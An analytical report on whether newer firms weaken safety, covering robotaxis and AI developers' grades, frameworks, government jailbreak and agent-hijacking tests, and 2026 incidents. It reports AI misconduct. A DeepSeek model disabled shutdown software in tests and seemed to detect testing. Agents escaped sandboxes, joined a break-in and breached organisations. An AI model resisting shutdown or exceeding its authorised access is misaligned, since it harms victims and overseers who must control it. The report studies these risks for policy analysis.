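The New York Times reported that month that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles without the operator intervening. Waymo had reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles in California. The companies drove on different roads and counted interventions differently, but a gap of that size suggests that Uber's software was far behind. Uber had therefore reduced human supervision while its system still needed frequent intervention. It had the money for a second operator, so a lack of money does not explain the decision.

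Cruise's most serious accident happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors, which had invested more than $10bn in the business, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise lost its franchise value after the accident, but the possibility of such a loss had not been enough to make the company careful or candid.

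In 2022, Cruise became the first company allowed to charge the public for fully driverless rides in San Francisco. Waymo therefore did not lead on every measure in these years, and Cruise was arguably as much a pioneer as an entrant in that market.

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. It began offering some rides without this employee in January 2026. By the middle of that month Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin, according to the news site Electrek. Electrek estimated from Tesla's financial results that the cars had covered about 800,000 miles, which would be one crash for every 57,000 miles. Many of the crashes were minor.

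Waymo has driven much further without anyone at the wheel, reaching 127 million miles by September 2025. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for Waymo, compared its first 56.7 million miles with human driving in the same cities and found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. But Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin.

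These figures do not establish how much safer Waymo is than Tesla, partly because Tesla's early mileage is far too small to measure the risk of rare disasters. Human drivers in the United States average a little over one death per 100 million miles, which is about 0.01 deaths per 800,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

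Human supervision can also make weaker software look better. If a company's software would crash every 20,000 miles but a human monitor prevents three out of four crashes, the company would record one crash every 80,000 miles. That is a lower rate than a rival whose unsupervised cars crash every 50,000 miles. Most of Tesla's early miles in Austin had a monitor on board, whereas Waymo's figures cover cars with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's crash rate was higher than Waymo's even with monitors, which makes it look worse, though the two counts cover different roads and include different kinds of crash.

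Reporting rules also make it hard to judge how safe automated cars are. Federal regulators require companies to report crashes of these cars, including many that a human driver would never report to the police, so comparing these reports with police records makes automated cars look more dangerous than they are. Tesla asked regulators to withhold its descriptions of the early Austin crashes as confidential, while Waymo's were public. Outsiders could therefore count Tesla's crashes but often couldn't tell whether its car had caused them. Passengers can see whether someone is in the front seat, but they can't judge the software any better than these outsiders can.

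Uber and Cruise are some evidence that well-funded entrants can accept thin safety margins, because both chose less protection than they could have afforded. Neither case shows that customers wanted thinner margins. Uber's test cars had to improve before the company could sell much, so it probably hurried mainly to catch up with Waymo.

### Who wanted the lower standard

The entrants' behaviour in the four markets makes more sense in light of who gained from a lower standard and who suffered from it.

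| Market | Who gained from a lower standard | Who bore most of the harm | How entrants compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | The airline, through lower costs or faster growth | Passengers | Worse on fatal accidents and incidents, with little difference on accidents overall |
| Credit ratings | The bond seller, who paid for the rating | Investors | More generous on mortgage bonds, stricter on insurers |
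| Emissions tests | The car owner, who paid for the test | The public | More lenient |
| Driverless cars | The company, through earlier deployment | Passengers and other road users | Serious failures at Uber and Cruise; Tesla's record too short to judge |

Entrants lowered their standards most clearly where paying customers wanted lower standards and other people bore the harm. Airline passengers wanted high standards, so the evidence on airlines is more mixed. Regulators also made a difference by inspecting airlines, though they did so unevenly, as the ValuJet case shows.

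General-purpose AI resembles different markets depending on the risk. A company that relies on a model for its accounts is much like an airline passenger, since it would suffer from a serious error but can hardly judge the chance of one in advance. Misuse most closely resembles emissions testing. A user who wants help with fraud gains from a weak filter and learns immediately whether a request got through, while the victim has no say in which model the user chooses. A free chatbot, like a garage with a capped fee, also cannot attract users by cutting its price.

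But almost every owner of a high-emission car wants a lenient test, while most chatbot users never ask for anything a good filter would block. These users have a reason to prefer a looser product only if the stricter one also refuses harmless requests, runs slower or is less capable. So an AI entrant that can block attackers without making the product worse for everyone else has less to gain from leniency than a new garage does.

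## Whether newer AI developers have weaker safeguards

Three of the nine AI developers in the most recent independent safety grading received an F. They are also the youngest, all founded in 2023. But the next youngest, Anthropic, ranked first, and the grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Government tests of newer developers' models and two well-documented controversies help show how much of the difference in grades reflects weaker safeguards.

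### Grades for nine developers

The table compares grades from the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* with those from the previous edition, published in December 2025. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Founded | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
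| Meta | 2004 | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | 2019 | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | 2023 | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | 2023 | Not graded | F (0.33) |

(The July text gives OpenAI a C+, but the cut-offs that the institute applied to the other companies make 2.28 a C.)

In July, the three companies founded in 2023 had an average grade of 0.48, and the other six averaged 1.67. Seven months earlier, in December, age made little difference outside the top three. xAI and DeepSeek averaged 1.10, and Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud averaged 1.07. The gap opened so quickly that it could mean the newcomers became less careful, but it could also come from how the institute assigns grades.

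The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release and whether it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then give each company letter grades in the areas they know best. They grade against an absolute standard and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area and then averages the six results.

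Most of the evidence comes from companies' own public documents and their answers to a questionnaire. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify these claims and that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the experts gave every indicator in an area equal weight, those four would determine about 7% of the overall grade.

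xAI returned the questionnaire for the December edition but not for the July one, while Meta did the opposite. xAI then fell from fourth place to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. xAI's largest falls were in governance and information sharing, whereas its grade for current harms was an F both times. Much of its decline may therefore reflect less openness, not weaker safeguards. The institute also added two indicators between the editions and changed some of the panel.

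The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. Most of its money comes from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021. Musk paid for its first research grants in 2015, but his company xAI still received an F. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a statement it organised against building superintelligence. A company that tests its products well but rejects the institute's politics would lose marks on both.

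### Who has published a safety framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first safety framework to September 2023 and counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and which safeguards it applies if it finds them. Five of the nine graded companies have a framework. The next table shows how long each took to introduce one after releasing its first chatbot or comparable model.

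| Company | First chatbot or comparable model | First framework | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2022 | December 2023 | 13 months |
| Meta | February 2023 | February 2025 | 24 months |
| Anthropic | March 2023 | September 2023 | 6 months |
| Google | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| Z.ai | March 2023 | None by June 2026 | More than 38 months |
| Alibaba | April 2023 | None by June 2026 | More than 37 months |
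| Mistral | September 2023 | None by June 2026 | More than 32 months |
| xAI | November 2023 | August 2025 | 21 months |
| DeepSeek | November 2023 | None by June 2026 | More than 30 months |

Measured this way, all nine companies entered within about a year of one another, and the latest entrants were not consistently the slowest to publish a safety framework. xAI took slightly less time than Meta, although it had other companies' frameworks to copy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai and Mistral promised to publish frameworks, but they had not done so two years later.

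A published framework may also have little effect. The experts on the July panel found that xAI's framework had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a release decision, which made its limits "effectively non-binding".

The record on system cards is similarly mixed. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its system card about six weeks later. Google took about three weeks to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI also scored near the bottom of the transparency index.

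Chinese developers publish much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine of them released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found safety results for 31 of those models, and only nine of the results were available by launch day. The count is strict because, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis ignored general statements about safety training and did not let a result for one model count for other sizes of the same model.

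SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these percentages, since a firm that releases ten sizes of one model and tests only the largest would score 10%. It gave no figure for US companies. The firms it scored may also have run tests without publishing them. The nine include Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which are among China's largest technology companies, so the lack of published tests is not limited to start-ups.

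### Government tests of newer models

Outsiders can test a model's safeguards directly, even when its developer discloses little about them. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), compared with 8% for the US models. Agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) running on the same DeepSeek model were twelve times as likely as those running on leading US models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

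CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its evaluations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs it, presented the results as a contest between "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. That article covers a later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which CAISI found that China was falling further behind in capability, while an independent index showed a steady gap. It does not dispute the safeguard results, and small choices of method cannot explain a gap as large as the one between 94% and 8%.

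TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI tested downloaded copies of the models, not DeepSeek's own service, which may have additional filters. The results therefore apply to businesses that run the models themselves. The US models were also generally more capable, so the test did not compare developers whose models posed the same level of danger.

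A later evaluation comes closer to doing so. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and used Opus 4.6 as one of the comparison models for safeguards. The results were mixed:

- GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks.
- It never refused in ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit, or attack on a software flaw, without a stated malicious purpose.
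- It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, but less often than other Chinese models.
- None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. Attacks that CAISI developed specially worked less well than on other open-weight models but better than on closed US ones.

Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2. If it is typical of newer Chinese models, the gap in safeguards has narrowed since the DeepSeek tests, but two evaluations of different companies cannot establish a trend.

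Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

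Those figures help in judging what a criminal could do with Kimi K3, but they do not show that Moonshot was less careful than its US rivals, because the institutes had switched off the US models' outer layer of safeguards to measure their full ability. CAISI evaluated an earlier Kimi model in late 2025, but only for capability and censorship, so it is unclear whether Moonshot's precautions have become stronger or weaker.

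UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of either model. Because closed models with similar abilities were already available, each adds little marginal risk, although the closed models came with monitoring and account bans.

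DeepSeek's safeguards seem to be improving. According to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Beijing group called Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several of them. When warned of imminent shutdown, the model still disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but only in 2% when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and took no money from the company. It cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested.

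### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas helped build a chatbot at Google and wanted to release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google executives had refused, saying at least once that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. It opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Shazeer later said that large companies faced too much brand risk to launch anything fun.

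This comparison is unusually good because the same engineers worked at both companies, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference. Google had a valuable name to protect and the start-up did not, which fits the franchise-value account. Google may also have had commercial reasons to hesitate, such as fear that a chatbot would hurt its search business.

Character.AI reported about 20 million monthly users in 2025. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued in October 2024, claiming that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into a sexualised relationship and contributed to his suicide. Her lawyers also argued that the company's founders had left Google to escape its safeguards. Other families brought similar cases. A federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families, and no court decided whether the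 chatbots had caused the harm.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children. Two months later Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. By its own account they were less than 10% of its users, so it lost relatively little business. Three years after launch, the company had more customers to lose than when it started, but it also faced pressure from lawsuits and regulators.

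Google eventually suffered the damage anyway. In August 2024 it rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed the start-up's technology, reportedly for $2.7bn. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Google to consider distancing itself from Character.AI, and members of the July 2026 panel cited the lawsuits when they graded Google DeepMind.

### Grok

xAI advertised a looser product from the beginning. When it announced Grok in November 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". In late December 2025 the social network X, which belongs to xAI, made it easy for users to have Grok alter photographs that other people had posted. Many asked for pictures of real women with most of their clothes removed.

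Grok posted its images publicly, so outsiders could count them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that it had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Musk said in mid-January that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

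The evidence about motive is weaker because it comes mostly from unnamed people. The Washington Post, citing former employees and others, reported in February 2026 that xAI had loosened its controls on sexual material while Musk pushed to make Grok more popular. It also reported that only two or three people had worked on safety at xAI for most of 2025. If that is right, the company chose to have a small safety team, since it could afford a larger one; it announced a $20bn funding round in the same month as the controversy.

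The Post cited figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. Worldwide publicity may account for some of that increase, and the figures do not show why people downloaded the app.

On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Five days later X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the UK's communications regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations that month.

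The feature gave customers what they wanted but harmed other people, as a lenient emissions test does. That may be why xAI restricted it only after a public outcry.

### A careful newcomer and careless leaders

Late entry does not by itself produce a weak safety margin. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it opened its chatbot, Claude, to customers in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. It had trained a version by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared speeding up a race, according to a 2024 article in Time. Anthropic also published the first safety framework and ranked first in both editions of the index.

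Anthropic leads a weak field, in which the best overall grade in either edition is a C+. One reviewer criticised the company in July for having no independent audit, and it has also weakened its promise to pause development.

The companies at the top of the index had the most serious known incidents of unauthorised access in 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined the July break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Malicious software that one model published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). According to The Indian Express,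 Australia said in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) is mainly about Kimi K3, a model from a newer developer. Frontier Security, a US company, claimed that the model had escaped from a British government testing environment and took this as evidence of insufficient controls. The article also mentions a similar breach at Meta.

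Counting these incidents would make the established developers look worst, but they run more tests on more capable models. Suppose an established developer runs 1,000 dangerous tests a year and agents escape in 0.3% of them, while a newcomer runs 50 and agents escape in 2%. The established developer would have three incidents and the newcomer one, even though agents are nearly seven times as likely to escape in each of the newcomer's tests. Incidents also depend on the test environment. UK AISI disclosed that in one of its own routine evaluations, agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

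Established US developers also disclose more. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published details although no comprehensive federal law required it. Chinese developers must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Their technical papers describe agents misusing network access they already had, and sometimes crashing internal systems, but no attack on an outside organisation. Colville doubts the public would hear of such an attack.

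The American record of openness has limits. Hugging Face announced the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been a small business with no security team, the incident might have stayed unknown for much longer.

### What could explain the gap

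Lack of money explains little of the difference in published policies. Writing a safety framework costs a small fraction of what training a model does, and METR's list of published frameworks includes one from Magic, a small coding start-up, while Alibaba has no framework. Money could matter more for the quality of testing. Z.ai had revenue of only $105m in 2025, according to CAISI, but investors valued it at $65bn in July 2026. A company valued that highly can raise the money for a safety team and has plenty to lose from a scandal.

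National law explains more of the difference between Chinese and US developers. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mostly cover applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess or publish what a powerful model could do. The law can also discourage disclosure. Colville reports that Z.ai removed a public list of software flaws its model had found, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. But the Future of Life Institute credits Chinese rules on labelling and incident reporting with giving firms a stronger baseline in some areas than Western companies have.

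But differences in law can't explain why Mistral and xAI got the lowest grades among Western companies. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has the most demanding AI law of the three regions, and came last. xAI operates under the same US laws as Anthropic and OpenAI. Size-based rules are also a poor explanation so far, because most of the gap appeared before they applied. They may matter later for a firm like Z.ai. If its revenue keeps doubling every year, it will pass the $500m threshold in the US state laws in 2028 and count as a large developer only from 2029.

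DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and, for many of its models, Mistral lack monitoring and account bans because they release open weights. As NDTV notes, Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models too, so the problem is not specific to China or to newcomers. Open release does not explain why a developer publishes no test results. It also doesn't fully explain weak refusals, because developers can train any model to refuse before releasing it, though users can often undo that training. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking shows that an open-weight model can do much better than DeepSeek's did in 2025.

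The most convincing explanation for Grok's weaker safeguards is that xAI accepted them in order to grow, since it had money, faced the same laws as its rivals and ran the product on its own servers. The same explanation is plausible for Character.AI, whose founders said that a large company would not have launched their product. For the Chinese start-ups, the law, the open release of their models and a choice to grow could each explain weaker safeguards, and the available tests can't separate these causes.

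Tests of newer developers' own apps and paid services could show whether their safeguards are weaker for reasons other than open weights. DeepSeek controls its chatbot as completely as OpenAI controls ChatGPT, and can filter questions, watch for abuse and close accounts. If its service had much weaker safeguards than a US rival's at the same level of capability, open weights could not be the reason. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 used downloaded copies, so they did not make this comparison.

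## How established AI developers respond to rivals

A newcomer can make AI less safe even if few people use its product, because established developers may relax their precautions to compete. In Polborn's model, every firm ends up with the same restrictions as the firm most eager to win. The evidence therefore has to come from what established developers did as rivals caught up.

### Google after ChatGPT

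In the best-known example, Google had offered its chatbot LaMDA to only a small number of people when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting that December, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, Entrepreneur reported. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that wrong answers posed much more "reputational risk" to Google than to a small start-up, so the company had to move more conservatively, according to CNBC. He was in effect describing franchise value, because Google, unlike OpenAI, had a trusted search engine to protect.

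Google soon became less cautious. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", and senior executives met to review the company's AI plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The New York Times reported this in January 2023, in an article republished by Deccan Herald, based on an internal slide presentation and two unnamed people. Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year. Its priorities for a demonstration of chatbot search included accuracy and safety, but it set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hate and misinformation without fully preventing them.

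The newspaper also reported that Google might "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by CCStartup. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful.

Internal slides are better evidence of motives than an outsider's guess, but these described plans and did not show how strict Google's standards had been before. ChatGPT may also have affected when Google released a chatbot more than whether it did. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Pichai as saying that in a different world Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that the version it had in 2022 still had a lot of issues. Google opened a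 chatbot to the public in March 2023, and in 2024 its AI search summaries became notorious for advising people to eat glue and rocks. More testing might have caught that mistake, though Google had already had well over a year to do it.

This episode remains the clearest case of an entrant's success leading an established company to take more risk, although Google has long since replaced the products involved.

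### Clauses about competitors

Several developers have since written rivals' behaviour into their safety frameworks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined these policies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

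| Developer and date of framework | How other companies' models could matter |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It might lower security if its model was no more capable than public models with weaker security |
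| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI attached the most detailed conditions to adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to confirm rigorously beforehand that the risk had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

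In February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but still says that some measures do little for society unless all relevant developers apply them.

Anthropic's policy changed the most. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It broadened the exception in October 2024. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that under version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to halt development of a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one. The promise also lapses if Anthropic believes it has no lead over its competitors. The company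 blamed the pace of AI progress and the lack of federal regulation.

### Marginal risk and the loosest developer

The companies defend these clauses by pointing to marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. On this reasoning, if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, refusing inconveniences customers without protecting anyone. Anthropic argued in its 2025 policy that its contribution to the risk would be small in such a case. Williams and colleagues accept that the idea is reasonable in general, and that marginal risk is easier to measure than the total risk of a rare catastrophe.

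Whether the argument holds depends on how easily dangerous users switch products. Suppose five developers have equally capable models and each receives 1,000 dangerous requests a year. One of them, a new entrant, blocks 60% of these requests. The other four block 95% but could relax their safeguards to block only 61%. The table shows how many requests would succeed.

| | Users stay with their developer | All users move to the entrant |
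|---|---|---|
| Established developers block 95% | 600 | 2,000 |
| Established developers block 61% | 1,960 | 2,000 |

The established developers' safeguards make no difference if every dangerous user finds the least restrictive product, but if users keep using their current products, relaxing the safeguards more than triples the number of successful requests.

Williams and colleagues doubt that dangerous users move so freely to the model with the weakest safeguards. Some won't know which model that is, and moving from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model can take technical skill. An attacker may also achieve more with two poorly guarded models than with either alone. Accidents fit the left-hand column better, since a person whose chatbot reinforces a delusion did not go looking for weak safeguards. Loss of control differs from both, because if one model has a 1% chance of escaping its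 developer's control, adding a second such model nearly doubles the chance that at least one will escape.

The example also shows that OpenAI could keep its promise to stay more protective than its rival by blocking only 61%. All the other developers may therefore lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one. By June 2026, several newer developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral, had published no framework that would stop them from setting that level very low. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could trigger a race to the bottom in this way.

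Safeguards could also weaken without a careless entrant. Suppose two developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, but each believes the other blocks only 90%. Both could cut their own rate to 91% and still believe they were the stricter one. If they kept underestimating each other by five points, they could both cut again to 87%. Such mistakes are likely because companies keep some safeguards confidential and, according to Williams and colleagues, seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own.

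Accurate estimates would not remove the problem entirely. If six companies each made one change that raised total risk by 5%, an increase each considered too small to matter, total risk would rise by 34%. After three such rounds, it would be 2.4 times its original level.

Older industries tend to compare new products with safer ones. Williams and colleagues cite a European transport regulation principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut precautions because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also warn that if a company adopts a safeguard and later drops it, it will struggle to claim in its legal defense that it could not have foreseen the harm.

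A clause that permits a company to relax its safeguards does not show that the company has done so. OpenAI has promised to announce publicly any use of its clause, which should make that use easier to trace. The wording may change, however, because OpenAI began rewriting its whole Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

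### Testing times and release dates

The evidence that rivalry has shortened safety testing comes mostly from unnamed insiders, and most of it concerns OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to rush their tests of GPT-4o and completed them in about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

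The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the GPT-4o launch forward to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google event the next day. The launch did take place a day before Google's event, but the complaint is only one side's account and does not prove why OpenAI chose the date.

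In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, rather than the months they once had. The newspaper linked the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Its updated framework, published the same month, described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower reviews by experts. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, so the number of days is an imperfect measure of a safety margin. But automation helps less with dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

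In December 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, according to an internal memo that the technology site The Information obtained and Goldman summarised. He delayed other projects, including advertising, and promised staff a new model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. The memo is evidence that a rival affected OpenAI's priorities, but not that the company shortened its safety tests. Delaying advertising cost OpenAI revenue and had no obvious effect on safety.

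The lawsuit and the memo both refer to Google, which entered the chatbot market late but was one of the world's richest companies and had invented much of the technology. The Financial Times named Google, Meta and xAI among the rivals OpenAI was racing. All three were well funded, so these accounts are better evidence that competition among such developers reduces testing than that small newcomers reduce it.

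### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back while rivals were close behind or ahead. OpenAI did so first, in August, when it stopped any work on its unreleased Astra model that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused two weeks of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares models for deployment, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

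Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that teams would be unable to proceed until they met the company's safety requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power required. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer that uses this monitoring can do about 17% less work than a rival that doesn't.

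A longer interruption followed in September, when OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

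OpenAI kept launching products. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits software flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, and it planned to admit the rest of its approved security customers within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company strictly limited access but still got a powerful product to the customers most likely to pay for it.

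Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters for misuse, which delayed some launches. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had moved earlier.

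OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins by its own agents, so they show that a bad enough scare can outweigh competitive pressure for a while. Anthropic had also had incidents that year, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that none of them had caused its delay. If so, the company chose to wait without an emergency, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. The wording of a safety framework, whether strict or loose, is evidently a poor guide to how a company will behave, although a voluntary delay is easier to abandon than a promised one.

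### Calls to slow down

Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

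Some people doubted that these companies would act. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and had just resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. Kim argued in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that no company wanted to be the first to slow down. Anthropic's delay in November is a partial answer to these doubts, because the company did not wait for its rivals to agree.

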